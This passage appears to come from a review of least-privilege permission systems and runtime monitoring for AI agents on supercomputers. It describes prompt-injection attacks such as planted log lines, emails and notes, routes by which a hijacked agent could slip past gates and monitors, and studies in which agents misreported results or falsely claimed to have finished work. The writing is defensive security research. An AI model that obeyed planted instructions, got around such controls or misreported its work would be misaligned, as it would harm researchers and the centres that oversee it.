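A compromised agent cannot influence the prediction because the classifier finishes before the agent reads its first file. In the project A example, an instruction planted in the job log would come too late to add project B to the permissions. This protection depends on a clean task description. If the researcher pastes an error message from the log into the request, any text planted in that message also reaches the classifier. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much access if an attacker has influenced the description.

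Other projects rely more on the agent. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains a main agent to write narrow permissions for its helpers. In one case, separate helpers studied satellite images, survey measurements and a legal text, and the task still succeeded. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trains an agent to use no more access than its task requires. Such training should reduce accidental misuse, but a hijacked main agent could write broad permissions for its helpers.

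### How often the prediction is wrong

Noyan's data consist of 600 tasks that a language model generated for a fictional company with six departments. Each task has a label listing the smallest set of permissions it needs, and an independent expert's labels agreed closely with these. Noyan used 500 tasks for training and 100 to compare three classifiers:

| | Word-frequency method | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
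|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an unneeded permission | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Tasks missing a needed permission | 43% | 11% | 21% |
| Precision | 0.765 | 0.842 | 0.897 |

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 types. Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial language model, received only six examples. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model, on the 500 tasks in about 14 minutes. A computing centre could run a model of this size itself instead of sending descriptions of unpublished research to an outside company.

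Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for practical use that required a precision of at least 0.90 and a missing permission on fewer than 10% of tasks. No version met both conditions. The strictest RoBERTa setting reached a precision of 0.941 but left out a needed permission on 27% of tasks. Replacing the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list of approved cases gave a better balance, with a precision of 0.940 and a needed permission missing on 18% of tasks, which would have failed or needed a person to approve more access.

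The over-granting was concentrated in a few permissions. The permission to read databases accounted for a quarter of the unneeded grants, because one label covered both harmless and sensitive data. Noyan argues that dividing such labels would now help more than improving the classifier. A supercomputing centre would have the same problem with a permission to "read project files" that covered both the student's training data and the confidential dataset.

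Noyan also estimated how much exposure the system removes, counting the riskiest permissions three times and the middle group twice. Compared with giving an agent all 15 permissions, the role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the exposure, and the ceiling and classifier together removed 84.4%. This strongly supports limiting permissions by task instead of by role alone. However, the measure also counts withholding permissions that the task needs as a reduction in exposure, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. With the ceiling and classifier together, 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed.

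The rules against dangerous pairs had no measurable effect while the recommended classifier was working. Without it, they reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan suggests applying the rules only when a running agent tries to use the second permission of a pair, which should block far fewer tasks, but has not tested this.

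All 600 tasks were legitimate, and the test tasks came from the same departments as the training tasks. The error rates therefore apply to familiar office work with no attacker involved. An attacker who could write part of the task description might cause errors much more often.

### Conseca: rules for each command

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google design that writes rules for individual commands. These rules can specify a directory, which fifteen labels cannot do. In the published design, a language model writes one policy for each user request, and an ordinary program then checks every action against it, although Noyan describes Conseca as generating a policy each time the agent tries an action.

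The policy model receives the request, descriptions of the available tools and any context the developer trusts. In the prototype, that context included email addresses and the names of files and directories, but not the contents of emails or files. For each command, the model specifies whether the agent may use it and with what arguments, and gives a human-readable reason. When Alice asked for replies to urgent work emails, the policy let the agent send messages only from her account, to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line, and did not let it delete anything.

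Tsai and Bagdasarian tried 20 file and email tasks on a Linux computer, using the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. The results are averages over five attempts:

| Policy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | 14.0 of 20 |
| Fixed policy that forbids only deletion | 12.2 of 20 |
| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 |
| Fixed policy that forbids all changes | 0 of 20 |

The evaluation of Conseca also included a planted email telling the agent to forward messages about security weaknesses. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out any actions requested in urgent emails.

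Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the policy model cannot predict actions that depend on data it has not seen. This limitation is important for research work. For example, an agent debugging a job has to decide what to do next based on the log. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) derives even narrower permissions, such as a transfer of $100 to Bob instead of transfers in general. Such narrow permissions suit tasks whose steps follow from the user's request, which is seldom true of debugging.

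Conseca's tests are the closest of these to supercomputer work because they involved real file commands, but they did not include a scheduler or a shared parallel filesystem. The prototype also treated file names as trusted, although on a shared filesystem a collaborator could have put a planted instruction in one. Programs are a bigger problem because a rule that allows `python test.py` allows whatever that script does. As with Faramesh, the centre would have to enforce the limits in the filesystem or a container.

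Even if each action is checked individually, a hijacked agent could combine several permitted steps to do something harmful, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out. For example, if one rule lets the agent copy results into a shared folder and another lets it publish that folder, the agent could publish the results.

### Matching scopes to a task by meaning

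An OAuth server normally receives the list of scopes an agent wants but not the user's instruction. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, add a trusted proxy between the user and the agent:

1. The proxy receives the user's prompt, keeps a copy and passes the prompt to the agent with a request number.
2. The agent decides which tools it needs and asks the proxy for the corresponding scopes.
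3. The proxy attaches the original prompt and sends the request to the authorisation server.
4. A language model at the server judges whether the task needs each tool.
5. The server issues a token for the scopes that pass.

The proxy gives the judge the original task description, so the agent cannot substitute its own. An instruction planted in a job log does not reach the judge, though one planted in a tool's description could. A hijacked agent can still choose which scopes to request, and may find a harmful one that the judge accepts as relevant.

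El Helou and colleagues, who work at Cisco, created a dataset called ASTRA to test the judge. It uses tools from 12 MCP servers, including those for GitHub and Wikipedia, and mixes suitable requests with unsuitable ones. They compared two methods. The first used a language model to describe an ideal tool for the task, and looked for the real tool with the most similar description. It classified 77% of requests correctly on single-tool tasks but rejected 45% of the valid ones. The second simply asked the model GPT-4o whether each tool suited the task:

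| Tools the task needs | Requests judged correctly | Needed tools approved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 99% |
| Two | 86% | 82% |
| Three | 72% | 57% |

The last column understates the difficulty, because a task usually needs all its tools. If the judge has a 57% chance of approving each of three tools, and the errors are independent, the chance of approving all three is 0.57³, or about 19%. El Helou and colleagues measured an under-granting rate of 78% for three-tool tasks, so only 22% of those tasks received every tool they needed.

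The judge did better on another dataset whose prompts often listed the steps, classifying 82% of requests correctly for three-tool tasks. Users could therefore get better permissions by describing the work in more detail, but to list every step of a diagnosis, a scientist would already need to know most of what she is asking the agent to find out.

Later papers report better results. *CAPMAS* (2026), tested partly on ASTRA, retrieved a perfect set of privileges for about 91% of requests. It took 17 milliseconds and never selected more than 10 of the 3,176 tools. *PRISM* (2026) learns roles from tasks that agents carry out in a sandbox, an isolated environment that researchers can reset. It then assigns each new task a role based only on its description. This reduced the possible damage to 15.9% of that under full access, while agents completed 78.2% of their tasks.

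Supercomputers lack some of what these methods need. CAPMAS compares a request with descriptions of known tools, but a research directory called `run17_new_v2` may have no description. PRISM's sandbox could be useful for small test problems, but it would be impractical to repeat a simulation of several thousand GPU-hours just to learn which permissions it needs.

### Agentic-ZTA: models at the decision point

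*Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has language models make the access decision for each request. Its system, built for a simulated military network of drones, vehicles and command servers, follows NIST's zero-trust design, with a group of AI agents as the policy decision point.

A coordinating agent first consults core agents that check identity, certificates and known threats. If any of them recommends refusal, the system refuses. Otherwise it consults supporting agents on matters such as the condition of the device and the rules for the data. Each agent returns a trust score, *s*, and its confidence in that score, *c*, both between 0 and 1. The system combines them into an average that gives more weight to confident agents:

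*T = (sum of c × s) / (sum of c)*

It allows the request if *T* reaches the threshold for that part of the network, which is 0.85 for the classified zone.

Suppose four agents report confidences of 0.95, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.70. The first three give a trust score of 1, but the last finds a problem and gives 0.2. Then *T* is 2.74 / 3.30, or 0.83, and the system refuses the request. If the last agent had reported a confidence of 0.50, *T* would be 2.70 / 3.10, or 0.87, and the system would allow it. The formula is deterministic, but a language model estimates its inputs.

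On 160 synthetic requests, Agentic-ZTA made the right decision 95% of the time, wrongly allowing three requests and wrongly refusing five. Roy and colleagues also wrote the same policies as fixed if-then rules, which decided all 160 correctly. The rules took 0.7 milliseconds for one sample request, while the models took 46 to 134 seconds per request on a computer without a GPU. Faster hardware would narrow the speed gap but would not correct the eight errors.

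Roy and colleagues argue that models can explain their decisions, respond to new kinds of attack and follow a changed policy without waiting for an administrator to write new rules. These abilities would be useful in a fast-changing network. Their accuracy test could not show that models can respond to new kinds of attack, because the fixed rules already covered every request in it. The requests described certificates, clearances, software updates and similar facts, which ordinary rules handle well. None included an assigned task, so the 95% figure does not show how well a model would enforce a task limit.

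### Repeatable decisions and misleading text

The same request under the same policy should always get the same access decision. A researcher whose overnight job failed for lack of permission needs to know whether it will fail again, and an investigator needs to reconstruct why the system let an agent open a file. Roy and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's answers less variable, and their system allowed all 90 copies of one valid request. They did not measure whether decisions on the full test set stayed the same across repeated runs, and they acknowledge they cannot guarantee this.

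Some uses of a model produce more repeatable permissions than others. Noyan's small classifier has saved weights and cutoffs, so a centre can rerun it and expect the same permissions, whereas a company can update a commercial model without the centre's knowledge. Conseca might generate different policies for the same request on different days, but the checks against each policy are repeatable, and the centre can save the policy and show it to the user.

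A model judge may also follow the planted text that misled the agent. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) warns that attackers can subvert language models that monitor agents. Roy and colleagues did not test Agentic-ZTA against prompt injection, even though its agents read retrieved policy text and details of each request. An attacker who could write to either source might influence several agents at once, because they all use the same underlying model.

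*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested web-browsing agents under the rule that only the user's task could authorise new access. When the researchers stated this rule to the model, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. When the web service enforced it, none of 70 did, although the agent sent the attacker's request every time. A scheduler or filesystem could refuse requests in the same way, but it would need a correct list of what the task allows.

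A sensible compromise is to have a model draft the permissions from clean text and ordinary software enforce them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes turning the user's instructions into structured permissions that people can review. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that cryptography can prevent an agent from expanding its permissions when it delegates them, even if a model chose the original scopes. The software then enforces the permissions reliably, including any mistakes in the draft.

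### Why did run 17 diverge?

Suppose the doctoral student asks an agent to "find out why run 17 diverged". A simulation diverges when its numbers grow out of control, so that a climate model might report temperatures of thousands of degrees. None of the tests above covered this kind of work on a supercomputer, but a careful system might derive four permissions from her sentence:

| Predicted permission | Problem |
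|---|---|
| Read run 17's directory | It leaves out run 16, the last run that worked |
| Read the project's input data | It includes the confidential dataset |
| Write to run 17's directory | The agent could overwrite the evidence |
| Submit test jobs | The sentence sets no limit on jobs or GPU-hours |

The first permission is too narrow and the next two are too broad. A better system might add run 16, exclude the confidential dataset and give the agent a separate folder for its tests.

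The computing budget is harder for the student to predict because it depends on when the error began. If run 17 used 64 GPUs and diverged after 40 hours, repeating it would take 2,560 GPU-hours. Restarting from a state saved one hour before the failure would take only 64, but that would not help if the error had begun on the first day.

The files that the agent needs also depend on the answer:

| Possible cause | Access needed to confirm it |
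|---|---|
| A time step that is too long | Run 17's settings and a short test job |
| A damaged input file | The original copy, perhaps in another group's storage |
| A changed software library | Run 16's records and the centre's software history |
| A faulty GPU | Hardware logs that only administrators can read |

The student is asking because she does not know which cause is correct, so no reader could determine the smallest sufficient set of permissions from her sentence at the start. Granting all of them would let an agent read administrators' logs to investigate what may be one bad setting, but with only the first, it could settle on a wrong explanation that fits the few files it can open.

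Even a clear task sometimes has no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. About 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3% of the Google tasks could be done with at least two minimal sets of permissions, neither of which contained the other. For example, an agent could read information about a project in Google's BigQuery database service with either of two permissions. One allows changes to data but covers 10 services, while the other is read-only but covers 27.

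The student could face a similar choice. The agent could compare runs 16 and 17 with either read-only access to the whole climate project, which would expose the confidential dataset, or read-and-write access to the two runs, which would put existing results at risk. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, who can then decide which risk matters more.

As with SciTokens, the agent could start with narrow access and request more as it learns, such as access to the input file that produced an impossible rainfall value. A classifier given only the student's original sentence has little basis for judging this request. Giving it the log as well would provide the necessary evidence, but an attacker could have planted a line there attributing the error to the confidential dataset.

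The script that started run 17 is a partial solution because it lists the run's input files and existed before the agent began. The centre could automatically approve read access to those files if nobody had changed the script since then. That would allow the rainfall file and exclude the confidential dataset, which run 17 never used. If the agent then needed an undamaged copy of the rainfall data from another group's storage, the student would have to decide whether to allow it, because the script does not list that copy.

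## Diamond Agent and Enclawed: checking each job an agent launches

A job script states the node count, time limit, queue and program as well as the input files. Software can check these details against fixed limits without interpreting a request such as "find out why run 17 diverged". The scheduler, or a check that runs before it, is therefore a natural place to enforce part of a task limit.

*Using coding agents on Alps*, guidance from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), warns that a container or other sandbox around an agent does not apply to the Slurm jobs the agent submits. Those jobs run with full access to the user's account, so an agent confined to project A's files could submit a job that reads project B's. CSCS points users to two early tools that intercept submissions and sandbox the jobs too, but neither covers jobs sent through FirecREST, another route to the scheduler.

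### What Slurm can already limit

*Resource Limits*, by Slurm's developer SchedMD, describes limits on the number of jobs, their size, their running time and their total processor or GPU time. Ordinarily, Slurm enforces the total by starting jobs until recorded usage reaches the limit, then killing those still running. In "safe" mode, it starts a job only if the job can finish within the remaining allowance. Safe mode usually suits research better, because a killed simulation may produce no useful results.

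An administrator could enter the doctoral student's limit of 200 GPU-hours in Slurm as 12,000 GPU-minutes. But Slurm attaches its limits to users, project accounts, queues and service classes, and has no category for a piece of work. The administrator could create a service class for the retraining alone, with a setting that stops Slurm from gradually discounting past usage and so slowly refilling the budget.

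Even then, the agent could avoid the limit by choosing an ordinary service class if the student's account can use one. Something outside the agent's control has to choose the class or check each request before it reaches Slurm.

### Diamond Agent and the resource envelope

*Diamond Agent* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that lets one agent use several supercomputers. The agent runs on the user's own machine. The service sends the agent's jobs through Globus Compute, which runs them at each centre through an endpoint that the user has authorised. This authorisation covers more than one task, as consents in Globus Auth do. The language model never receives the credentials.

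Each job has a resource envelope, which states the least it needs to run correctly and the most it could usefully use. The envelope covers processors, GPUs, memory, nodes and time, as well as requirements such as the type of GPU. A job goes through these steps:

1. The user writes the envelope, or a language model drafts it from a description of the task. A draft includes the model's reasons and a confidence score.
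2. Software checks that the envelope is valid.
3. Fixed rules check each queue on each supercomputer for the user's authorisation, suitable hardware, time limits and site policy. They also check that the predicted cost fits the credit that the user has allowed the task to spend at that site.
4. The service chooses a job size for each remaining queue. It starts from the envelope's maximum and reduces it to what the site allows and has free.
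5. It adds the estimated waiting, preparation and running times, and submits the job to the queue with the earliest expected finish.

A high confidence score cannot override the rules. When Xie and colleagues requested at least 200 GB of memory per GPU, which none of the machines had, the service rejected the request at every site.

The model still influences how much the job gets. Because the service starts from the maximum, a hijacked agent could inflate the envelope to obtain a larger job. The credit limit and the site's rules would then have to contain the damage.

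The main evaluation measured speed. In 19 rounds, the team submitted copies of the same job to several suitable queues at almost the same time, for a total of 83 jobs on four American supercomputers. Always using one machine gave a median delay of 42 seconds behind the fastest copy, compared with four seconds for Diamond Agent's choices. Picking the shortest queue also gave a median delay of four seconds, and its average completion time was 738 seconds, lower than Diamond Agent's 817. Most of the benefit therefore came from checking current queues.

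The drafted envelopes also produced usable jobs, though not always the best ones. For one training job, the service chose four GPUs, the maximum the draft allowed. The job took 345 seconds, including a long wait in the queue, compared with 58 seconds on one GPU.

Isambard's operators reported that programs queried the scheduler many times a second. Diamond Agent could help with this problem because its service watches the jobs and wakes the agent when there is a result. In two trials, coding agents stayed inactive for 37 and 84 minutes and made no status requests.

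There is much less evidence on security. Xie and colleagues did not test a hijacked agent. They acknowledge that the service does not isolate a job's code, which runs with the user's permissions. They leave controls on cumulative node-hours to future work, so an agent could split a large amount of computing into many tasks that each satisfy the rules.

*LARA-HPC* (Dawson, Beal and colleagues, 2026) restricts the job script more tightly. A person writes a template with a few blanks, such as the number of nodes, and the model can fill in only those blanks. In a sample template for Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, the queue and the two-hour time limit are fixed. The model has no direct access to a shell or the scheduler.

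Before submission, the simulation program performs a dry run, which checks the inputs and estimates the memory needed without running the full calculation. This can catch some scientific mistakes, such as a magnetic setting that is physically impossible for a hydrogen atom. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that a workflow can pass the dry run and still use a weak method or fail to answer the user's question.

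### Enclawed's launch gate

Enclawed is a security system that checks an agent's commands and continues to control its jobs after they start. Metere, who describes the system, works for the company that makes it, also called Enclawed. The company has a commercial interest in the results because it sells the Enclaweder, a hardware device that holds signing keys, which Metere presents as necessary for full protection. The company has published the core software and the experiment scripts, so others can repeat many of the tests.

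The launch gate examines each command before the agent's command tool runs it:

1. A parser splits the command into its parts and follows any scripts it calls, looking for jobs that they would start.
2. For a batch job, the gate also reads the job script and the resources it requests.
3. The gate identifies the scheduler, program, number of processes, nodes, time, queue and project account.
4. It compares these with the site's policy, which can list permitted programs, queues and accounts, cap the size and time of a job, and set a lifetime budget in node-hours. One node-hour is the use of one node for one hour.
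5. It allows or refuses the launch and records the decision.

The gate refuses any launch it cannot fully parse. For example, a script may set the number of nodes with a variable whose value is unknown until the command runs. The gate cannot check that number in advance, so it refuses the launch even if a person might guess that the number will be small.

Like Faramesh, the gate always makes the same decision about a given command if the policy and remaining budget haven't changed. Planted text can change which command the agent proposes, but not the rules the gate applies.

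This approach depends on the gate and the scheduler interpreting a command the same way, so a small parsing error could defeat a strict policy. During development, the parser briefly read a request for 64 processes as a request for two. In another case, the gate checked one file when the scheduler would have run a different one. Metere fixed both faults.

A gate can also refuse legitimate work. ASCEND's checker searched for forbidden words and refused three legitimate requests. Liu and colleagues explain that a comment and two pieces of documentation had mentioned prohibited actions only to warn against them. Enclawed's parser examines the structure of commands, which should avoid many such mistakes, but it will refuse unusual commands it does not recognise. A centre can count false refusals by first running the gate in a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them.

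Metere offers this kind of control as an alternative to banning agents from submitting jobs or requiring a person to approve every one. The gate covers only launches made through the agent's command tool, so Enclawed relies on its other controls to block any other route to the scheduler.

### A budget of 50 node-hours

Suppose the student's supercomputer has four GPUs in each node. Her limit of 200 GPU-hours is then 50 node-hours. The centre sets this as the agent's lifetime budget and charges each job for all the time it requests. The agent makes five requests, some of them after reading planted instructions:

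| Request | Node-hours | Decision from the budget alone | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model on 4 nodes for 5 hours | 20 | Allow | 30 |
| Run an unrelated job on 64 nodes for 10 hours | 640 | Refuse | 30 |
| Train again on 4 nodes for 5 hours, with a physical constant changed by planted text | 20 | Allow | 10 |
| Copy the confidential dataset, using 1 node for 6 minutes | 0.1 | Allow | 9.9 |
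| Repeat the correct training on 4 nodes for 5 hours | 20 | Refuse | 9.9 |

The budget prevents the largest waste of computing time. The unrelated job would have used about 5% of the climate project's allocation, which is 12,500 node-hours on this machine. With the budget, the agent can use at most 0.4%, whatever instructions it follows.

The first and third requests use the same amount of the budget, so a budget check cannot distinguish the correct training from the altered one. Copying the confidential dataset may do the most harm, but it uses almost none of the budget. A list of permitted programs would stop the copy if copying required an unlisted program. The list might not help if the approved training program can read any directory the agent names.

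The last request is legitimate, but the altered run has already used the hours that request needs. The student would have to ask for a larger budget, which might at least lead her to find out what used the hours.

A per-request limit would be weaker than this running total. Under ASCEND's threshold of eight node-hours per request, for example, an agent could submit 100 jobs of seven node-hours each without needing approval.

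### Control after the job starts

An expired login does not normally stop a job that is already running. Enclawed instead makes the job depend on a lease, a short permission that it must keep renewing. A large simulation consists of many processes running in parallel, and Enclawed places a small supervisor program around each one. Control then works as follows:

1. The supervisor regularly sends a signed message confirming that the node's hardware device reports no tampering.
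2. A group of coordinating computers checks the message and renews the lease. Several coordinators have to agree, so one compromised computer cannot grant a lease by itself.
3. If the lease runs out, the supervisor pauses the process. It resumes the process when a new lease arrives.
4. If the device reports tampering or an operator removes the node from the group, the supervisor kills the process.

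In one test, Metere shut down two of the four coordinators. All 16 agents and the simulations they were running paused within about eight seconds, then continued after the coordinators restarted. This is a useful default for unattended work, because a job that loses contact with the control system pauses instead of running unsupervised.

Neither the device nor the coordinators check whether the job is doing what the user wanted, so the training job with the altered constant could keep renewing its lease until it finished. A program in the job could also stop the supervisor, since both normally run under the same account. A centre can give the supervisor a separate account, but this requires privileges that Enclawed does not otherwise need.

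### Tests on one computer

To test the gate, Metere ran 16 agents on Gemma 4, a small language model with eight billion parameters. Each agent had to run LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms, and report the pressure of a fluid at an assigned temperature. The policy allowed only this program, with one process per job.

Four agents also received planted instructions to start a much larger job and archive the user's home directory, two in notes they had to read and two as part of their task. In the main run, three of the four tried to obey. Over five runs, the gate denied all 24 launches prompted by planted instructions and allowed all 108 legitimate ones.

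These results are good evidence that the gate can handle commands written by a real model. But the test was easy in one respect, because the planted jobs clearly broke a very narrow policy. A research project that uses many programs and job sizes would need a broader policy, which would leave more room for harmful jobs that comply with it.

Supervision added about three seconds to the start-up of a 16-process simulation and did not measurably slow the calculation. The delay was 21% of a job lasting less than 13 seconds, but would be under 0.1% of an hour-long job. All the experiments ran on one computer with 16 processor cores, so they do not show how much time supervision would add on a supercomputer with thousands of nodes.

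### Permitted jobs with wrong results

In the main test, 15 of the 16 agents ran the simulation at the right temperature, but only ten reported a pressure, and five of those pressures were within 1% of the value in the agent's own log. Two agents, for example, reported a sum instead of an average. In an earlier run with less exact instructions, 12 agents used the program's default settings and labelled the result with their assigned temperature.

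Most of these agents had received no planted instructions. The gate correctly allowed their jobs under its policy, and the wrong answers had the expected format. Metere found the errors by recalculating the pressures from the logs, and acknowledges that a permitted job can compute the wrong thing or the agent can misreport a correct result.

A stronger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but larger models also misreport their work. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on research problems based on 15 papers. Of the 135 submissions, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent falsely claimed to have completed work.

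*Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes numbers that no experiment produced from real numbers reported for the wrong experiment. The 12 agents that mislabelled the default simulation made the second mistake. Searching the logs for the reported number would not catch this mistake, because the number would be there. The check also has to confirm which settings produced the number.

### Four checks on results

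For calculations with serious consequences, such as those used to certify an aircraft or a medical device, Metere recommends that the site take four precautions:

1. Set the input files and parameters itself.
2. Run the job under an account that the agent cannot use.
3. Recalculate every result from the program's own output instead of accepting the agent's report.
4. Independently verify every number that will inform a decision.

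Setting the inputs and using a separate account would stop the agent from changing the physical constant in the student's model. They would also prevent much of the work people want agents to do, since an agent repairing a simulation may need to edit its settings. A practical compromise would be to let the agent experiment in a test directory and have a person review its changes before the final run under the protected account. PegasusAI Studio does not provide this separation because its agents and jobs share the user's account.

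Recalculating from the program's output catches an agent that misreports a result. *gwBenchmarks* (2026), which tested agents on gravitational-wave astronomy, found that an agent's own report of success was sometimes not valid scientific evidence, and warned against letting the same agent produce a result and judge whether it was correct. But if the simulation used the wrong value for the physical constant, recalculating from the output will only reproduce the wrong answer.

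Independent verification therefore needs evidence from outside the run, such as a known solution, a different program or a physical measurement. Repeating the simulation with the same altered constant would give the same false result. Small differences between runs do not prove tampering, because parallel programs may add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

The checking program needs testing too. Liu and colleagues built one for a heat-flow problem with a known exact solution, then deliberately introduced ten defects into the calculation. In the first test, the checker detected only six. Three of the misses came from faults in the test, but in the fourth, the checker accepted a run that used less precise arithmetic than the task required. After corrections, the checker detected all ten.

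An exact comparison also exposed errors in the geophysics program that ASCEND's agent sped up. Liu and colleagues required the new parallel version to match the original's output bit for bit. When the outputs differed, the agent traced the cause to two faults in the published program. One erased parts of the front of a simulated flow, leaving 13% fewer wet cells after two simulated minutes. The program still finished normally, and its output looked plausible.

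## AEGIS: checking a running agent's behaviour against its task

AEGIS monitors an agent while it runs, whereas a launch gate examines a job before it starts and recalculating the results can expose some errors afterwards. Li, who introduced the term "hijacked authorised agent", and three colleagues built AEGIS and describe it in *Attestation is All You Need*. A centre writes down what the agent's task allows and monitors the agent's use of files, programs and the network. If the agent goes outside those limits, the scheduler slows or stops it.

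The AEGIS team calls this behavioural attestation. In computer security, attestation usually means that one machine gives another evidence about its condition. *RFC 9334*, a standard description from the IETF, gives the example of a bank's system that might refuse to deal with a computer unless it is known to be in a good state. A separate verifier judges the evidence, and the bank's system acts on the result.

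AEGIS keeps this arrangement but collects evidence about what the agent has done, such as which files it opened, because checking the agent's code would not reveal a hijacking.

### A profile for one task

The written limits form a constraint profile, which has five parts: data, network, tools, execution and data flow. For the researcher's agent that has to find out why a job in project A failed, the profile might look like this, with illustrative field names:

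```yaml
slurm_job: 481207
data:
  read: [/projects/A/run-112, /software]
  write: [/projects/A/run-112]
  deny: [/projects/B]
  max_read: 20 GB
network:
  allow: [model.example.org]
  max_sent: 50 MB
tools:
  allow: [python3, grep, tail, sbatch]
execution:
  max_runtime: 2 hours
  max_memory: 32 GB
data_flow:
  stay_within: project A
  share_with_other_agents: false
```

The agent may contact only the service that runs its language model, and may send it no more than 50 MB. It may start four programs. The last part of the profile forbids the agent from moving data out of project A or exchanging files with other agents. The profile includes `/software` because most programs open shared libraries when they start. If the researcher left it out, harmless commands would count as violations.

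The user can write the profile, the centre can supply a template for a common kind of work such as training a model, or a language model can infer the profile from the task description. AEGIS then signs the profile and ties it to the agent's Slurm job ID so that an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive one.

AEGIS ties the profile to a job, but many agents do not run inside one. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, recorded activity on Harvard's research cluster from 7 July to 1 August and found coding agents running on the login nodes under their users' ordinary accounts. An agent there has no Slurm job number to which AEGIS could attach a profile, and no job that the scheduler could suspend. An agent on a laptop, where BriCS tells Isambard users to keep theirs, would be even harder to monitor or suspend.

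A centre could require agents to run inside Slurm jobs. It would also have to attach a profile to every job an agent submits, because each new job gets its own number.

### From a file read to a suspended job

Once the agent is running, AEGIS works as follows:

1. A monitor on each compute node records when the agent opens, reads or writes a file, connects to another computer, sends data or starts a program. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel.
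2. Every second by default, the monitor combines these records with running totals and a digital fingerprint of the agent's process. It signs the bundle and sends it to a central verifier.
3. The verifier compares the evidence with the profile. It also sends the nodes random challenges, which prevent a node from holding back its reports.
4. The verifier decides how serious any violation is and writes the decision to a log. Each log entry depends on the one before it, so investigators can detect later changes.
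5. AEGIS asks Slurm to carry out the response.

The response depends on the verdict:

| Violation | Response |
|---|---|
| Minor | Limit the agent's processor time and memory |
| Moderate | Withdraw its access to shared files |
| Severe | Suspend the Slurm job |
| Critical | End the job and revoke its credentials |

Suspension suits research because a person can investigate and then let the job continue. Withdrawing file access could do more damage, even though AEGIS reserves it for less serious violations. A simulation that has run for three days may fail if it cannot open its next input file.

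The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes a file and another reads it within a set time, AEGIS raises an alert. This can expose a leak in which one hijacked agent leaves data for a second agent to send out, and neither looks suspicious by itself. But research groups share files constantly, so their profiles must list the sharing they expect.

### Four attacks on one node

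The AEGIS team ran four kinds of attack on a single compute node with 256 processor cores. It repeated each attack three times, and AEGIS detected all 12:

| How the attack reached the agent | Rules that caught it | Median data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text in a shared file | Forbidden path and unapproved address | 68 bytes |
| Text left by another user's job on the same node | Unapproved address | 50 bytes |
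| A compromised tool | Sensitive file and limits on sending data out | 519 bytes |
| Several agents working together | Forbidden paths and sharing between agents | 503 bytes |

The median time to detection was about 500 milliseconds for every attack because the team started each one halfway through a one-second reporting period. An attack that began just after a report would normally go undetected for almost a second. With a reporting period of a tenth of a second, detection took 50 milliseconds, and with a ten-second period it took five seconds.

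The small amounts of data also reflect the attacks that the team chose, not a 500-byte limit in AEGIS. An agent sending data at one gigabit per second could send more than 60 megabytes in half a second. The reported times also end at detection, so they exclude the time Slurm then takes to act.

The tests show that the monitor and verifier work together on real hardware and respond quickly. They are much weaker evidence of how many attacks AEGIS would catch in practice, because the team designed both the attacks and the rules. In two of the four attacks, the agent contacted an address not on its approved list, which is one of the easiest violations to recognise.

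The main concern in *Attestation is All You Need* is a harder case, in which data leave through the agent's approved, encrypted connection to its language model. AEGIS can limit how much data the agent sends over that connection, but it does not inspect the content. A live test confined to that connection would have been more informative.

### Simpler defences and missing parts

The team also built four simpler defences and compared them with AEGIS on the same four attacks, replaying fixed sequences of actions in a simulated environment. AEGIS caught all four. A network filter that looks for leaking data, a system that audits file access and a strict sandbox each caught two. Software that monitors each agent separately for unusual behaviour caught none.

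Prevention and detection count equally in these totals, although the sandbox blocked its two attacks and AEGIS reports an attack after it has begun. A centre could reasonably use both, a sandbox to stop obvious violations and AEGIS to look for the rest.

The team also removed parts of AEGIS one at a time. It missed one attack without its limits on data volume, and one each without its checks for sensitive files, sharing between agents and known injection text. This pattern is partly due to the design, since the team paired each part with the attack it was meant to catch. With only its rules about file paths, AEGIS caught none of the four attacks, which suggests that profiles need to list more than directories.

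An optional check in AEGIS searches tool outputs and messages between agents for text patterns from earlier injection attacks. It is off by default, and without it AEGIS missed the simulated attack through a compromised tool. The live version of that attack also broke ordinary rules, so the check may not always be necessary. But the perfect score in the simulation depended on this check, and the team elsewhere criticises pattern matching because attackers can disguise their text.

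### Slowdowns and false alarms

The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's capacity in the live attack tests. The monitor on the node adds more overhead. In tests of programs that repeated a single operation, monitoring made opening files take 24% longer, reading files 28% longer, and making network connections 4% longer.

These are worst cases, because most scientific programs spend much of their time calculating. In the simulation, the slowdown was 0.33% for jobs that mainly compute and 3.87% for jobs that mainly read and write files. With 500 agents it was about 4%. Two of the 16 simulated configurations exceeded 5%.

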